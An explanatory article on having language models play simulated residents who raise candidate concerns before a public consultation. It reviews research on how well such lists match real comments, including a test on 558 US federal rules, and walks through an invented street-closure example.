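# Simulated citizens before public consultation: how they could raise concerns for real residents to check, and what could go wrong

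## What is a simulated first round of consultation, and why is it proposed?

In a public consultation, a public body asks people affected by a proposal, such as a street redesign, quarantine rule or draft regulation, for their views before it decides. Some researchers and planners now propose adding a simulated first round before the ordinary consultation opens. Planners would instruct a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text, which writes replies to instructions) to answer as a series of residents they describe and to object to the draft plan. They would compile the objections into a list for real residents to confirm, correct, reject or add to. Planners can produce the first list without hearing from any residents, which makes the method quick and cheap but also causes most of its problems.

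### What consultation is for

Consultation gives people a say between elections. It also lets officials learn things that residents, firms and unions know and they do not. US federal rulemaking offers unusually good evidence of this. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, considers them and then issues the final rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million such comments, sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to trace them into the final rules. About 30% of commenters brought specialised knowledge. When a comment concerned a provision that the agency later modified, the final text used the commenter's own wording in about 11% of cases. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26%. These figures rest on rough labels (a human check of 70 confirmed 80%), but they suggest that agencies read at least some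 of the comments.

A full consultation has four stages. In scoping, the public body works out what the problem is and whom it affects. It then writes a draft, takes comments on the draft, and decides, ideally telling people what it did with their comments and why. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes how Cambridge, in England, went through the early stages in 2024. The city asked residents about design guidelines for its northern neighbourhoods, wrote five principles based on their answers, and then asked residents to comment on the draft.

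### What goes wrong with it

Many consultations skip the first of those conversations. In US rulemaking, officials normally invite comment formally only after they have written a proposed rule and have choices to defend. Some public bodies consult mainly because the law requires it, which *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, from the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), calls "tick-the-box" consultation. Others run overlapping consultations on similar questions until people tire of answering.

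Then there is the matter of who turns up. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings from 115 California cities and matched public speakers to voter records. In a given year, about one registered voter in a thousand spoke at a meeting. The speakers differed from other registered voters in every respect the two economists measured:

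| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |
| Registered Democrats | 53.7% | 48.2% |

Most people who speak do so more than once. Land use and zoning, the subject planners consult on most often, draws especially large numbers. The comparison probably makes the meetings look more representative than they are, since it leaves out residents who cannot or do not register to vote.

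The pattern also appears outside California. Martin and Venugopal cite an earlier study by Einstein, Palmer and Glick of planning and zoning boards around Boston, where speakers were on average eight years older than voters overall. In the one town that Einstein and colleagues examined closely, homeowners made up 78% of attendees and 61% of the population. Easier access does not clearly correct this imbalance. When California cities stopped allowing comments by video or telephone after the pandemic, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change.

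The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 33 member countries. On average, 8% of respondents had joined a public consultation in the past year and 7% had attended a town hall meeting. Only 32% thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. When asked whether a policy would change if a majority opposed it, 39% thought it probably would and 41% thought it would not. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports that the share expecting change has risen by three points since 2023 in the 17 countries with figures for every round.

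People with these doubts also tend to trust government less. About 40% of people report high or moderately high trust in their national government. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that trust is 47 percentage points higher among people who think they have a say in politics than among people who think they have none. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because people who already trust a government are readier to believe that it listens.

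People who think elected officials do not care what people like them want are 16 points less likely to trust the national government than people who do not think so. For people who complain of too few chances to talk to officials, the OECD found a gap of just 3 points. Having too few chances to speak therefore seems to matter much less for trust than suspecting that nobody is listening. A simulated first round might improve what goes into a consultation, but it does not make officials act on the results, and the OECD reports broad agreement among researchers that no AI tool can repair the link between consultation and official action.

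### Language models, personas and simulated citizens

A simulated citizen is a language model instructed to answer as a particular resident or stakeholder. The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next likely word, based on patterns in its training text. If its instructions describe a person, it will reply in that person's voice. This description, called a persona, may cover age, job, home and views. Planners can draw personas from census data or have the model invent them.

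John Rountree and John Gastil, two American scholars of public deliberation, had GPT-4o, a model now several generations old, invent a set of personas and write out their discussion of mental health in US schools. They describe the simulation in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (*Journal of Deliberative Democracy*, 2026). The simulated student wanted counsellors who understood students' cultures. A simulated parent asked where the information would go if schools began to track pupils' mental health. The simulated head teacher pointed out that some students in unsafe homes do not want their parents told. Rountree and Gastil admit that the conversation is far tidier than any real meeting, but an official drafting a school policy would want to have thought about the parent's privacy question.

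A simulated first round differs from the use of AI in consultation that readers have probably heard of, which is software that sorts or summarises comments real people have sent. That was the most common use among the 50 cases behind the Bertelsmann Stiftung's brief, accounting for 15 of them. PlanAI, a tool that the University of Liverpool built with the planning service for Greater Cambridge, is typical. In a trial it summarised three planning consultations in 16 minutes, where staff had needed 18.5 hours, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a post from the digital team of the British housing ministry. Such a summary can omit a minority view or blur a technical one. But an official who doubts a line in it can check the submissions, which isn't possible with a simulated citizen's objection because no real person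 submitted it.

The OECD sorts AI tools for participation into nine types, none of which describes simulated citizens. It calls one type "simulation", but uses the word for software that pictures possible futures. Helsinki, for instance, used an image generator to help residents and businesses imagine new uses for three streets closed to cars.

### The proposal, step by step

Suppose planners want to redesign a street by adding bike lanes and trees and removing parking. They first give the model the draft plan and a set of personas, such as a shopkeeper, a wheelchair user, a nurse on night shifts and a landlord, then ask each persona what is wrong with the plan.

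They then merge the replies into a list and remove duplicates. Each entry is a candidate concern, an issue that a simulated citizen has raised but no real resident has yet confirmed. An example might be "Delivery vans will have nowhere to stop in the mornings".

Real residents then check the concerns the personas raised. A shopkeeper on the actual street might confirm the point about vans. Or she might say that deliveries have always come through the back lane, and that she is worried instead about the Saturday market, which no persona mentioned. Planners record what residents confirm, correct or add, and drop what residents reject.

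The ordinary consultation opens only after residents have checked the list of concerns, and the planners may already have changed the draft by then. If the planners skip the residents' check, they have only an unchecked list of concerns that a language model wrote about a street.

### The case for it

Citizens' assemblies and similar bodies bring together randomly selected people, give them time, information and a facilitator, and ask them for recommendations. Rountree and Gastil say these bodies work well but are slow and expensive, and few decisions ever go to one. They suggest that simulations could bring some of the benefits of deliberation to places that will never hold a full assembly. They want simulation to support human judgement rather than replace it, and they say that handing deliberation over to a model entirely would be undemocratic.

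Rountree and Gastil's main example concerns speed. Oregon convened a citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19 in July and August 2020. This was quick for such a body, but the controversies it was meant to advise on were already well under way. So Rountree and Gastil imagine a public health official in a small country such as New Zealand, preparing for the next pandemic. Before any emergency, the official tries out different simulated discussions, adding information about the country's demographics, culture and politics until the discussions seem rich enough to be useful. Then the World Health Organization warns of a new virus that resembles COVID-19 but has worrying differences.

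The official has 72 hours to gather informal feedback. A simulated discussion takes minutes. It covers contentious issues from the last lockdown, such as travel abroad, the length of quarantine, contact tracing and the vaccine rollout, and it can bring up older grievances, including the colonial history of infection among indigenous people. The model also drafts a five-page summary, which the official spends an hour editing. Community groups that have agreed in advance to respond at short notice then comment on the summary or the whole transcript. Rountree and Gastil argue that a concrete starting point helps people focus, and that this could be decisive with three days to go, though they concede that it might seem odd to place machine-written documents between an official and the communities concerned.

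This is a good example because the realistic alternative is so poor. Three days is too short for a citizens' assembly, so the choice is between phone calls alone and a simulation followed by some phone calls. It is much less clear that the same reasoning applies to a local plan with a two-year timetable, where the council would have time to ask people directly.

The example is also imaginary, and Rountree and Gastil did not try it out. They assume for the sake of argument that sufficiently accurate simulations are possible, and ask what they should be used for. At one point they suggest that governments short of money might use simulations in place of advisory assemblies. This seems to go further than their own principle allows, because the simulation would replace the assembly instead of serving as a first round before it.

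### Four claimed gains

Four benefits recur in the arguments for a simulated first round: earlier warning, low cost, absent viewpoints and a more focused consultation.

Earlier warning is the most straightforward reason. If planners can see the likely objections while the draft is still easy to change, they can fix the simple ones before anybody has to complain. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, describe the attraction as an "efficient preview" of which arguments will come up and where disagreement will persist, although their results made them doubtful about much of it. An experiment on a street redesign modelled on one in Lausanne, Switzerland, shows the kind of gap a preview might catch. The city's consultation material described the design and its benefits but gave neither the cost nor the construction timetable. Hausladen, Argota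 Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, showed similar material to 200 real people online and let them ask a chatbot questions. Of these participants, 36% asked what the project would cost and 15% asked how long it would take. People do not need to live in Lausanne to think of those questions, and a simulated resident would very likely have raised them.

Running a model for a few minutes costs almost nothing compared with hiring a hall, recruiting participants and paying facilitators. Checking the results with real residents is not cheap, because staff have to find them and listen to them. This check is part of a simulated first round, so a price that leaves it out is incomplete.

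The claim that simulation can supply absent viewpoints responds to the figures on who attends meetings. If renters, younger people and night-shift workers do not come, a model can at least put forward what they might have said. Rountree and Gastil defend this only for low-stakes discussions, and say organisers should never do it instead of trying to reach marginalised communities. They also warn that the text used to train models over-represents people who are better off and online. *StreetDesignAI* (2026), which uses simulated personas to give street designers early feedback on cycling infrastructure, notes that models may produce generic or idealised comments and misrepresent marginalised users. The people missing from meetings may well be under-represented in the training text too, so the simulation is likely to be weakest for the groups planners most want it to represent.

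Finally, a list gives people something to react to. Busy residents can respond to a page of specific concerns more easily than they can comment on a long planning document. Rountree and Gastil offer this as a reasonable expectation, not a finding. The obvious worry is that people will talk mainly about what is on the list.

### Suggesting concerns and counting them

To give early warning, a simulation only has to bring up points worth checking, not measure how many residents share them. Suppose planners run 30 simulated residents on the street redesign and 18 object to the loss of parking. Somebody will write "60% opposed" in a report, but nobody sampled the town's residents. The figure depends on which personas the planners chose, how they phrased the instruction and what the model tends to write about parking.

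Jang and colleagues separate two uses of simulation. Argument surfacing looks for points that someone might raise, without claiming how many people would raise them. Population simulation estimates what share of a real population, or of a group within it, holds a view. Commercial pressure favours the second use. Hausladen and colleagues describe a market of venture-funded firms that sell "synthetic audiences" as a way to predict how the public will react to a proposal. On the Lausanne case, Hausladen and colleagues argue that a city can learn from a simulated audience that people might ask about cost, but not how many need to ask, and that the city needs to know this share to judge whether the omission matters.

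Evidence that a model can list residents' objections is not evidence that it can predict how opinion divides, or vice versa. A model could write every objection that a town's residents would make and still get the proportions badly wrong. It could also predict the result of a yes-or-no poll quite well but miss the one objection, from a single wheelchair user, that ought to change the design. Such an objection doesn't need majority support if it is true, and a resident who knows the street can often tell whether it is.

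To test argument surfacing, researchers need a record of what real people said about a real proposal, so that they can count how many simulated concerns people also raised and how many of people's concerns the simulation missed. To test population simulation, they need a representative survey with results broken down by group, so that they can compare percentages. Such surveys are plentiful, but records of what people said take much more work to assemble, because someone has to read the comments and decide when two differently worded complaints are the same. Jang and colleagues found that their simulated citizens misjudged public opinion but produced varied arguments on both sides, so they suggest argument surfacing as the more promising use. However, they had only opinion data to test against and could not check whether real Koreans would make those arguments.

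## How do simulated citizens produce a list of concerns?

Someone has to make a choice at every step from the draft plan to the list of candidate concerns, and a bad choice can introduce errors that are hard to spot in the finished list.

In an invented example, a council wants to close Chapel Street to through traffic. The street has a primary school at its north end and a clinic at its south end, and the council would put planters across the road halfway between them.

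### Describing the plan

The council's transport team writes the briefing that the model will receive:

> Planters will close Chapel Street to motor vehicles at its midpoint, between the school and the clinic. Drivers will still be able to reach every address from one end or the other. The closure will apply at all times. About 4,000 vehicles a day use the street as a short cut, and removing them will make the air cleaner and the school gate safer.

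All of this could be true, but the team wants the closure to go ahead and has left out what an opponent would mention first, which is where the 4,000 vehicles will go. The model may well produce the objection that they will use other streets, since people say this about almost every road closure. It cannot predict that they will use Mill Road, past another school, unless the briefing mentions Mill Road. If planners supply only the promoter's facts, they will tend to get objections that could apply to any street. It would help to include a map, traffic counts for the neighbouring roads and the bus routes, and to ask a known opponent what is missing.

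The objections that simulated citizens raise can also come from their briefing. *Multi-Generative Agent Collective Decision-Making in Urban Planning* (Gao, Xu and Dao, 2024) simulated a debate about a 14-acre site in Kendall Square, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A software agent playing the government opened with the background and the pros and cons of two options, low-income housing or a shopping mall. It told the other agents that there was land and money for only one. A simulated student then raised the strain on public services, but it was hard to tell whether the model had come up with this concern or repeated it from the briefing.

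A neutral briefing can also cause problems if it is thin. *Generative AI in Participatory Urban Planning* (Jauhiainen, Hakanpää and colleagues, 2026) used simulated people in Turku, Finland, to judge a prototype planning tool that shows proposals inside a 3D model of the city. Three simulated experts received a neutral description of 173 words, and fifty simulated residents answered a survey about the tool. When a question presupposes experience, a language model will make some up. One resident reported that "planning meetings became easier because I understood maps beforehand", and another that flood maps had changed their view of development. The meetings were fictional, and the full city model did not yet exist.

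### Choosing whom to simulate

The council decides to simulate residents of the street, parents, patients, clinic staff, shopkeepers and cyclists. Nobody thinks to include the childminder who collects children from two schools at a quarter past three and has no time for a detour. Her problem will be on the list only if one of the simulated citizens happens to raise it.

No planner can list everyone a decision affects. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of software that helps doctors write clinical notes. It also affects patients, who never use it, and their families, carers, insurers and hospital managers, so listing everyone starts to look impossible. The paper recommends finding the people with most at stake early and involving them throughout. For a street closure, this probably means asking someone who works on the street.

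Planners can also have the model suggest who is affected, as the tool *The Empty Chair* (2025) does from a meeting transcript. In *Synthetic Participatory Planning of Shared Automated Electric Mobility Systems*, Yu and McKinley (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to create ten stakeholders for a plan to bring shared driverless electric vehicles to Montreal, and gave no further details. In the run they published, it produced a city planner, a transport engineer, a policy maker, an environmental advocate, a community representative, a technology entrepreneur, an academic, a local business owner, a transit official and a public safety official. The list had no ordinary passenger, no disabled traveller and no bus or taxi driver, although driverless vehicles could replace such drivers.

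The answer also changes from run to run. In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, Ofsa and Topcu (2025) tested the much older GPT-3.5 on a NASA design problem, a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. They had drawn up their own list of 12 stakeholders. Over 25 runs, the model found about seven of them on average, but which ones it found varied. Only NASA's administration and its mission operations staff appeared in every run. Current models would surely find more, but it is still worth asking several times and pooling the answers, because doing so takes little effort.

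### Writing the personas

To turn a category such as "clinic patient" into a simulated person with possible objections, planners can add details from the census, interviews, workshops or the model's own guesses.

Census figures often cover one characteristic at a time, such as the share of people over 65 or the share who rent. Drawing each characteristic separately will produce some implausible personas. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. The paper avoids this problem by using US Census Bureau data that records age, sex, race and state in combination, with each combination called a census cell. Personas built this way are realistic but lack the details that usually explain why someone objects to a proposal. For example, people rarely object to a road closure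 because of their age bracket.

The usual remedy is to have a model fill in the missing details. Li and colleagues tested how much detail a model can safely add, using about a million personas and six openly available models. They started with census data alone, then had a model add measurable facts such as income and occupation, then subjective ones such as politics and hobbies. In the last version, the model wrote a free-form description. They tested the personas by having models answer survey questions and vote in character.

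Using Llama 3.1 70B, Li and colleagues found that personas built only from census data came closest to the real result of the 2024 US presidential election. As the model wrote more of each persona, the simulated vote moved to the left, until the Democrat won every state. The fuller personas were also more cheerful, and preferred a more expensive green car to a cheaper ordinary one. A list of concerns doesn't try to count how many people hold each view, but cheerful personas with green tastes still seem a poor choice for finding out what drivers will dislike about a street closure.

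In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, an early study of two districts of Beijing, Zhou, Jin and their colleagues (2024) created 1,000 simulated residents per district from census figures on gender, age, education and family size, and had a GPT model add a short description to each. They worried that this would neglect people with particular needs, so they deliberately added some, including 10 elderly people living alone and 10 families with a sick member. Each resident received information only about land within 500 metres of home, so nobody could object to losing a hospital a kilometre away, although people do care most about what is nearby.

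Interviews give a persona details that a census doesn't record. Gao and colleagues interviewed people around Kendall Square about their work, their lives and a local development scheme. They condensed the interviews into eight stakeholder personas, including a resident, a property developer and an advocate for people on low incomes. Each persona had a role, demographic details, a passage on daily life and values, a task and a required format. The student persona, for instance, lived in a dormitory, walked to campus and sometimes felt unsafe because of homeless and mentally ill people in a nearby square. The researchers had to summarise because the length of the instructions was limited, and they warn that their own biases may have affected the summaries. If a persona repeats a worry that an interviewee mentioned, the simulation hasn't found anything new, because the planners could have taken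 that worry straight from the interview.

Simulated citizens can be given priorities gathered from real people in workshops. *A Role-Based Multi-Agent Model for Climate Adaptation Deliberation Across Living Labs* (Gürcan, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for local groups that examine proposals for adapting to climate change. Real stakeholders compare criteria two at a time, such as cost against environmental impact, and the researchers convert the answers into approximate weights. The model then uses fixed rules to calculate how satisfied each stakeholder would be with a proposal. This ties the simulation to what real people said they valued. But researchers can't learn from a heavy weight on cost that taxi fares to the clinic are about to rise.

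The council writes six personas for Chapel Street. Two are enough to show how the method works. The first began as a census cell for a woman in her seventies who rents, lives alone and has no car, and the model added the rest:

> You are Joan, 74, a retired school cook. You live alone in a rented flat a mile north of Chapel Street and do not own a car. You have arthritis in both knees. Twice a month you take a taxi to the clinic.

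The second comes from a short interview at the school gate, with the name and some details changed:

> You are Daniel, 36, a warehouse worker. Your daughter goes to the school on Chapel Street and your son to a nursery just south of the clinic. You drive them there before your shift starts at nine. Your employer docks your pay if you are late.

The model invented Joan's arthritis and her taxi, but a real father described the drive to the nursery. Both personas seem equally believable.

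### Asking for objections

The wording of a question limits which concerns simulated residents can raise. Zhou and Jin told theirs to say whether they were satisfied with nearby land use and, if not, to suggest changes in under 100 words. One simulated woman of 40 replied that she was satisfied. Dissatisfied residents could ask only for a school, hospital, clinic, business area, office area, recreation area, park or open space, so they could not have asked for a safer crossing or lower rents. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues for open questions, which let simulated respondents give reasons and raise concerns that the designer of a fixed list did not foresee.

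Yu and McKinley instead instructed the model to produce exactly five issues and five objectives, so any sixth issue would be left out. Their instructions also called for three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of one another's answers and answer again, followed by 90 minutes of brainstorming. Yu and McKinley explain that they used these words as settings and did not simulate the conversations.

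Planners must then decide whether the personas should answer alone or talk to one another. Zhou and Jin had them talk in three rounds. In each round, 50 simulated residents spoke while the others listened, and the model passed a summary to the next round. After the first round, the woman who had been satisfied read that a neighbour wanted a clinic in Area 3 and a recreation area in Area 9. She then asked for both to support her neighbours, although Area 3 was not within 500 metres of her home.

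Exchanges between agents make the list of concerns harder to interpret, whether or not they change the agents' views, because a request that one agent copied from another looks like an independent one. It seems safer to ask each agent alone first and keep those answers.

The council asks Joan and Daniel separately what is wrong with the plan for them. The model writes this for Joan:

> I can see why the parents want it, and less traffic would be nice. But my taxi comes from the north. Either it goes the long way round and I pay for that, or it drops me at the planters and I walk the rest, which is too far with my knees. There is nowhere to sit down on the way. I also wonder how an ambulance would get past.

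And this for Daniel:

> I want the school gate to be safe, so I support the idea. But I have to get to the nursery afterwards. If I have to drive all the way round, I'll be late for work. Other parents will be turning their cars outside the school, which could be more dangerous than what we have now. The traffic will just go down other streets. Emergency vehicles need a way through as well. And why close it all day when the problem lasts half an hour?

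Both begin by approving of the scheme, as simulated citizens typically do. Gao and colleagues found that their agents lacked strong opinions and deferred to one another's needs, despite instructions to think of their own interests. The student who sometimes felt unsafe supported low-income housing and described the strain on public services as an opportunity for the community to rally together. A real student might think the same, but the researchers noticed what they called an "embedded moral standard" in all the agents and suspected that OpenAI had put it there. Planners can ask the agents for objections only, as the council did, but they cannot be sure the agents will object as strongly as an angry resident would.

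### Splitting and merging

Joan's reply contains four points and Daniel's contains five. A person, or more often a second model, has to split them up, because a resident cannot sensibly confirm or reject a whole paragraph. Spangher and colleagues did this with real comments on US regulations, using a language model to break them into 13.6 million claims, each a specific statement about something that is or could be in the rule. People then checked 50 labels from each of 11 stages of the work and found 95% of them correct.

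The main danger here is that rewording a concern can change its meaning. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) tested a language model that rewrote people's descriptions of what they wanted from software. The rewritten versions scored higher than the originals for clarity and even for matching what people meant, but the rewriting occasionally changed the meaning. A real person can notice such a change and object, but Joan is simulated, so nobody will object for her if "too far with my knees" becomes "the clinic is inaccessible".

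Some systems therefore tie each claim to the passage it came from and use another model to remove claims that the passage does not support. *Stakeholder Suite* (2025), a system for mapping public debates about projects such as power lines, works this way. Its developers found the filter effective, but it sometimes removed valid arguments when the context was ambiguous. For a first list, losing a valid argument is worse than keeping an unsupported one, because residents can strike out a bad entry but will not see a deleted one.

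Concerns that make the same point are hard to merge when they are worded differently. Spangher and colleagues used a standard technique for finding near-identical texts, which works well on campaign letters that thousands of people have copied but misses paraphrases. To compare individual claims, they used a language model to sort pairs into those that make the same point, those that take opposite sides, and those that only share a topic. Planners need the same distinctions. Joan was the only persona to mention that there is nowhere to sit, and a bench may be the cheapest improvement anyone suggests. If planners merge by topic, her remark will be lost in an entry called "accessibility" that also covers the long walk and the taxi fare.

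Repeated summarising does similar damage. In one of the summaries that Zhou and Jin published, a single resident with a sick relative asks for a hospital, a clinic, a recreation area, a park and open space. In a later summary, given to the planning agent for a different part of the district, the same five requests come from "residents with health concerns", so one household has become a group, apparently in another neighbourhood.

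For Chapel Street, the council merges only the two remarks about emergency vehicles. Nine claims become eight candidate concerns.

### Recording where each concern came from

The council then notes which persona raised each concern and which part of the plan it is about:

| Candidate concern | Persona | Part of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis from the north will charge more to reach the clinic | Joan | Access from one end only |
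| The walk from the planters to the clinic is too far for some patients | Joan | Position of the planters |
| There is nowhere to sit between the planters and the clinic | Joan | Not in the plan |
| Emergency vehicles may not be able to get past the planters | Joan, Daniel | Design of the planters |
| Parents with children at both ends will be late for work | Daniel | Access from one end only |
| Cars turning outside the school could endanger children | Daniel | Access from one end only |
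| Traffic will move to other streets | Daniel | Not in the plan |
| The closure lasts all day, but the problem lasts half an hour | Daniel | Hours of closure |

The last column shows the planners where to look, and also what the plan leaves out if the form has a place for omissions. Spangher and colleagues linked claims to the parts of a rule that require, permit or forbid something, but left the agency's reasons for the rule to later work. They note that many real comments attack those reasons. A resident who doubted that 4,000 vehicles a day use Chapel Street would be disputing the case for the plan, so the table would need a row for that too.

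The names in the persona column let planners check what each concern rests on. The concern about the taxi fare, for example, depends on a detail that a model made up about Joan, so the council should ask the clinic how many patients actually come by taxi. It should also keep the original replies, the exact instructions and the name of the model, which are needed to trace a strange entry to its source. The number of names does not show how common a concern is, so the two names beside the emergency vehicles do not make that concern twice as common as the one about the bench.

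Researchers vary in how much of their material they publish. Zhou and Jin printed examples of their instructions and raw replies, which is why readers can see the wandering requests. Jauhiainen and colleagues published their survey questions but withheld the data, citing "privacy restrictions", although every respondent was synthetic.

### What researchers have built so far

The council's next step would be to take the eight concerns to real people on Chapel Street. None of the six research systems that come closest to this procedure reports doing so:

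| System | What went in | What came out | Did residents check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall Square, Gao and colleagues | Interviews and two options for the site | Written arguments and scores from 0 to 10 | No |
| Beijing, Zhou and Jin | Census figures and a land-use map | A revised land-use plan | No |
| Montreal, Yu and McKinley | Short instructions, written with city reports in mind | Objectives, three 20-year plans and a recommendation | No |
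| Turku, Jauhiainen and colleagues | Model-written personas and a short description of the tool | 50 survey responses and three interviews | No |
| AGORA, Cho and Wu | Template personas and two standard test networks | Bus networks, with critiques and votes along the way | No |
| Climate model, Gürcan and colleagues | Designed to take priorities from workshops | Support or opposition, and a final decision | Not yet |

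The three oldest of the six studies date from 2024 and used models that are now well out of date. Their designs are more useful today than their replies, which are a poor guide to what a current model would write. Most of the six used objections as input for something else, rather than to produce a list of concerns.

In Beijing, for example, simulated residents listed the facilities they needed, and a planning agent revised the map after each discussion. Zhou and Jin reported that in one district the simulated residents could reach 78.7% of these facilities within 500 metres of home, more than under plans by professional designers. This score doesn't measure how well the plan would meet the needs of the 85,000 people who actually live there.

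*AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026) tested how much a transit plan depends on who comes to the meeting. Planners can't test this with real residents, because they can't rerun the same meeting with different people. From a pool of 64 personas, Cho and Wu drew groups of eight, some representative and others skewed towards groups such as affluent older drivers or people who rely on buses. Each persona criticised a proposed bus network and voted on it, and a planning agent revised the network for up to eight rounds. Who attended made no statistically significant difference to the overall results. Cho and Wu present this as a test of the process rather than a copy of real meetings, and they leave comparison with real participation records to future work. For a planner who wanted candidate concerns, the written criticisms would probably be more useful than the final network.

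Gürcan and colleagues also plan to check their model with participants, and describe their work so far as a design. The Kendall Square team was best placed to add a check by residents, because it had already interviewed local people, who could have read its written arguments in a few minutes.

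## Do simulated citizens raise the concerns that real people raise?

Researchers can test a list of simulated concerns without holding a new consultation. They give a model a proposal that real people have already commented on, ask it what people are likely to say, and compare its answers with the comments.

Precision and recall measure how well the simulated concerns match real ones. Suppose the council then consults residents about Chapel Street in the ordinary way, and they raise ten distinct concerns, including four of the council's eight candidate concerns. Precision is the share of simulated concerns that real people also raised, here four out of eight, or 50%. Recall is the share of real people's concerns that the simulation also raised, here four out of ten, or 40%. The council would have spent time on four concerns that nobody raised, and six of the residents' concerns would have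 surprised it.

Recall and precision should be read together, because planners can nearly always improve recall by asking for more concerns. A list of 80 candidates might include nine of the ten concerns residents raise, but precision would fall to 11% and somebody would have to read all 80.

### A test on 558 federal rules

The largest test of this kind is DOCKETBench, which Spangher and colleagues built from their collection of comments on US federal rules. They chose 558 rulemakings where the proposed rule had between 5 and 100 provisions (single requirements, permissions or prohibitions) and where they could tie at least three of the public's claims to particular provisions. This gave them 43,371 different claims by real commenters, about 78 per rule.

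Spangher and colleagues gave five models a summary of each rule's provisions and asked what members of the public were likely to say. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) and two from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B). Each model listed as many claims as it predicted real commenters would make, and marked which provision each claim was about. In a second version, the model wrote seven lists, one each in the role of a company or trade association, a trade union, an advocacy group, an expert body, a state or local government, a law firm and an ordinary individual. The researchers then pooled the seven lists.

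For each simulated claim, software selected up to three of the most similar real claims about the same rule. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each pair made the same point, took opposite sides, made different points on one subject, or were unrelated. Only "same" counted as a match. A person who judged 52 of the pairs without seeing the model's labels agreed with it on 86.5% of them, which is good enough for the large differences below but not for the small ones. Because of the limit of three, a list of 50 claims can match at most 150 real ones, so measured recall will be low on the rules that drew the most comments.

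| Model | Claims per rule, plain | Claims per rule, personas | Precision, plain | Precision, personas | Recall, plain | Recall, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 99 | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | 151 | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 166 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 | 30 | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 175 | 22.1% | not given | 35.1% | not given |

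With plain instructions, only 18 to 30% of the simulated claims matched anything a real commenter had said, and the models missed well over half of what commenters said. GPT-5, the strongest of the five models on most other tests, had the smallest share of matching claims.

Recall alone can overstate how much personas help. With personas, GPT-5's recall rose from 37.8% to 60.4%, but it also wrote three times as many claims, and precision barely changed. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, as its recall rose even though it wrote about half as many claims with personas. This is hard to explain because the number of its claims that matched a real one also fell, from about nine per rule to six.

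### What this means for the people who read the list

Across all the rules, GPT-5 wrote 52 claims per rule under plain instructions, and about 8 of them matched a claim made by real people. With personas, it wrote 166 per rule, and about 30 matched. Residents would thus have to read 114 more claims per rule to get about 22 more matches. At 20 seconds per claim, a volunteer would need 55 minutes for the longer list and 17 for the shorter one. The seven personas probably repeated one another, so merging duplicates would shorten the list, but it would also remove some of the 30 matches.

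Asking for fewer claims doesn't solve the problem. Spangher and colleagues tried limits from 5 to 50 claims per rule, and precision changed by less than half a percentage point. A planner who asks for the five most likely objections would therefore get about the same share of wrong ones as a planner who asks for 50.

The list also doesn't show a planner which parts of a draft will be contentious, because it contains objections to nearly every part. Real commenters concentrated on 46% of a rule's provisions and ignored the rest, while the models spread their claims over 78 to 99% of them. GPT-5-mini wrote about 46 claims per rule, whether the public had made a handful or thousands.

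The most useful improvement came when Spangher and colleagues gave GPT-5 facts that people had cited in comments on other rules. Its precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, more than personas achieved, although its recall fell to 28.6%. They conclude that "the missing ingredient is information, not instruction". This is a reason to improve the Chapel Street briefing before working on Joan's life story.

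### What the models leave out

Most of the unmatched claims were about subjects that commenters had discussed. Under plain instructions, 62% of GPT-5's claims made a point about one of these subjects that no commenter had made. Another 17% resembled nothing in the comments.

Spangher and colleagues also sorted claims by what the commenter wanted and what kind of argument they gave. The differences between GPT-5-mini and the public were very large:

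| Kind of claim | GPT-5-mini | Real commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a change to the provision | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes it outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Supports it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argues from procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argues from values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argues from costs and other economic effects | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Argues from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A typical procedural claim is that a provision is unclear or doesn't give enough detail about how it would be implemented. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could write that about almost any document, and an official learns little from it.

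The instructions may explain part of the gap, because a request for concrete points about specific provisions is unlikely to produce a flat "no". But Spangher and colleagues had also split the real comments into points about particular provisions, and nearly a third of those were still outright opposition. A council that relied on the model's list would expect to discuss amendments and might instead face a campaign to scrap the scheme.

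Experience matters more than its 5.8% suggests, because officials often have no other way of finding out such things as the shopkeeper's back-lane deliveries.

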